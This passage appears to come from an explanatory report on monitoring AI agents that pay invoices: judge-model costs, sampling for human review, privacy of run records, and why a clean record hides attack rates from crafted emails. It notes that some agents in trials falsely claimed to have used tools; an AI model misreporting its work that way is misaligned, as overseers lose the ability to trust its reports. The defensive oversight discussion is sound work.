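The computing costs of monitoring may be small for one company. Li estimated that judging a short answer costs $0.00156 with a strong model and $0.000195 with a cheap one. Even if an invoice run were 50 times as long, a strong model could check 1,000 runs a month for about $80. In Li's main set-up, a cheap model scored everything and a strong one checked a sample, which cost 64% as much as judging everything with the strong model. A less sensitive version cost 21% as much.

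Human review takes more time as the volume grows. At ten minutes each, the 12 runs that the invoice monitor flags each month would take a clerk two hours to review. A vendor with 10,000 such customers would have 120,000 flagged runs a month. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 hours, so the vendor would have to review a sample.

Bousetouane proposes that experts write the tests, traps and scoring rules, and that software apply them to every version. In trials totalling 23,500 agent turns, some agents again claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. A program can check such claims against the run record. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software ran the trials, but the practical advice doesn't depend on that product. The invoice company can have a program check every payment and have clerks handle disputed cases.

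Some human review is still necessary. El Filali and Bedar recommend using people to check that judging models haven't drifted from human standards. Bousetouane cites research showing that people who only watch an automated process can lose track of it and then intervene less well. A clerk who sees only correct payments may start approving them without reading them. Mixing known failures into the review queue would show how many the clerk catches.

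Monitoring also creates privacy risks, because run records contain bank details, prices and private correspondence. Sending these records to an outside judging model gives another company access to them, and copying traffic puts the same data in a second place. The company deploying the system can replace each account number with a consistent code, so that a monitor can still detect a changed payee. It can also limit who reads the records and delete them after a fixed period.

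Deleting emails too soon would make a late complaint hard to investigate. If suppliers wait 60 days for payment, a theft may go unnoticed for longer than that. El Filali and Bedar want evaluation results to be open to audit. The company can support this by keeping version numbers, thresholds and verdicts longer than the emails.

### What a quiet record leaves out

A year without a recorded wrong payment can mean that nobody attacked, that every attack failed, or that nobody noticed the successful ones. Bousetouane points out that logs may contain few examples of rare but critical risks.

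Suppose two AI agents each face one attack a year, and the company notices 90% of wrong payments. If attacks on the first agent succeed 0.5% of the time, the chance that the company notices no wrong payment that year is 99.6%. If attacks on the second succeed 25% of the time, the chance is still 78%. Both agents will probably have a clean record after a year, although attacks on the second succeed 50 times as often. If nobody attacks either agent, the company can't use their records to tell them apart at all.

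Live records are more useful for estimating how often attacks occur, which was the least certain number in the company's loss calculation. If clerks and filters identify ten crafted emails in a year, there were at least ten attacks, even if none caused a loss. The company can use that count in its estimate instead of a guess, and take the success rate from its latest test with fresh attacks.
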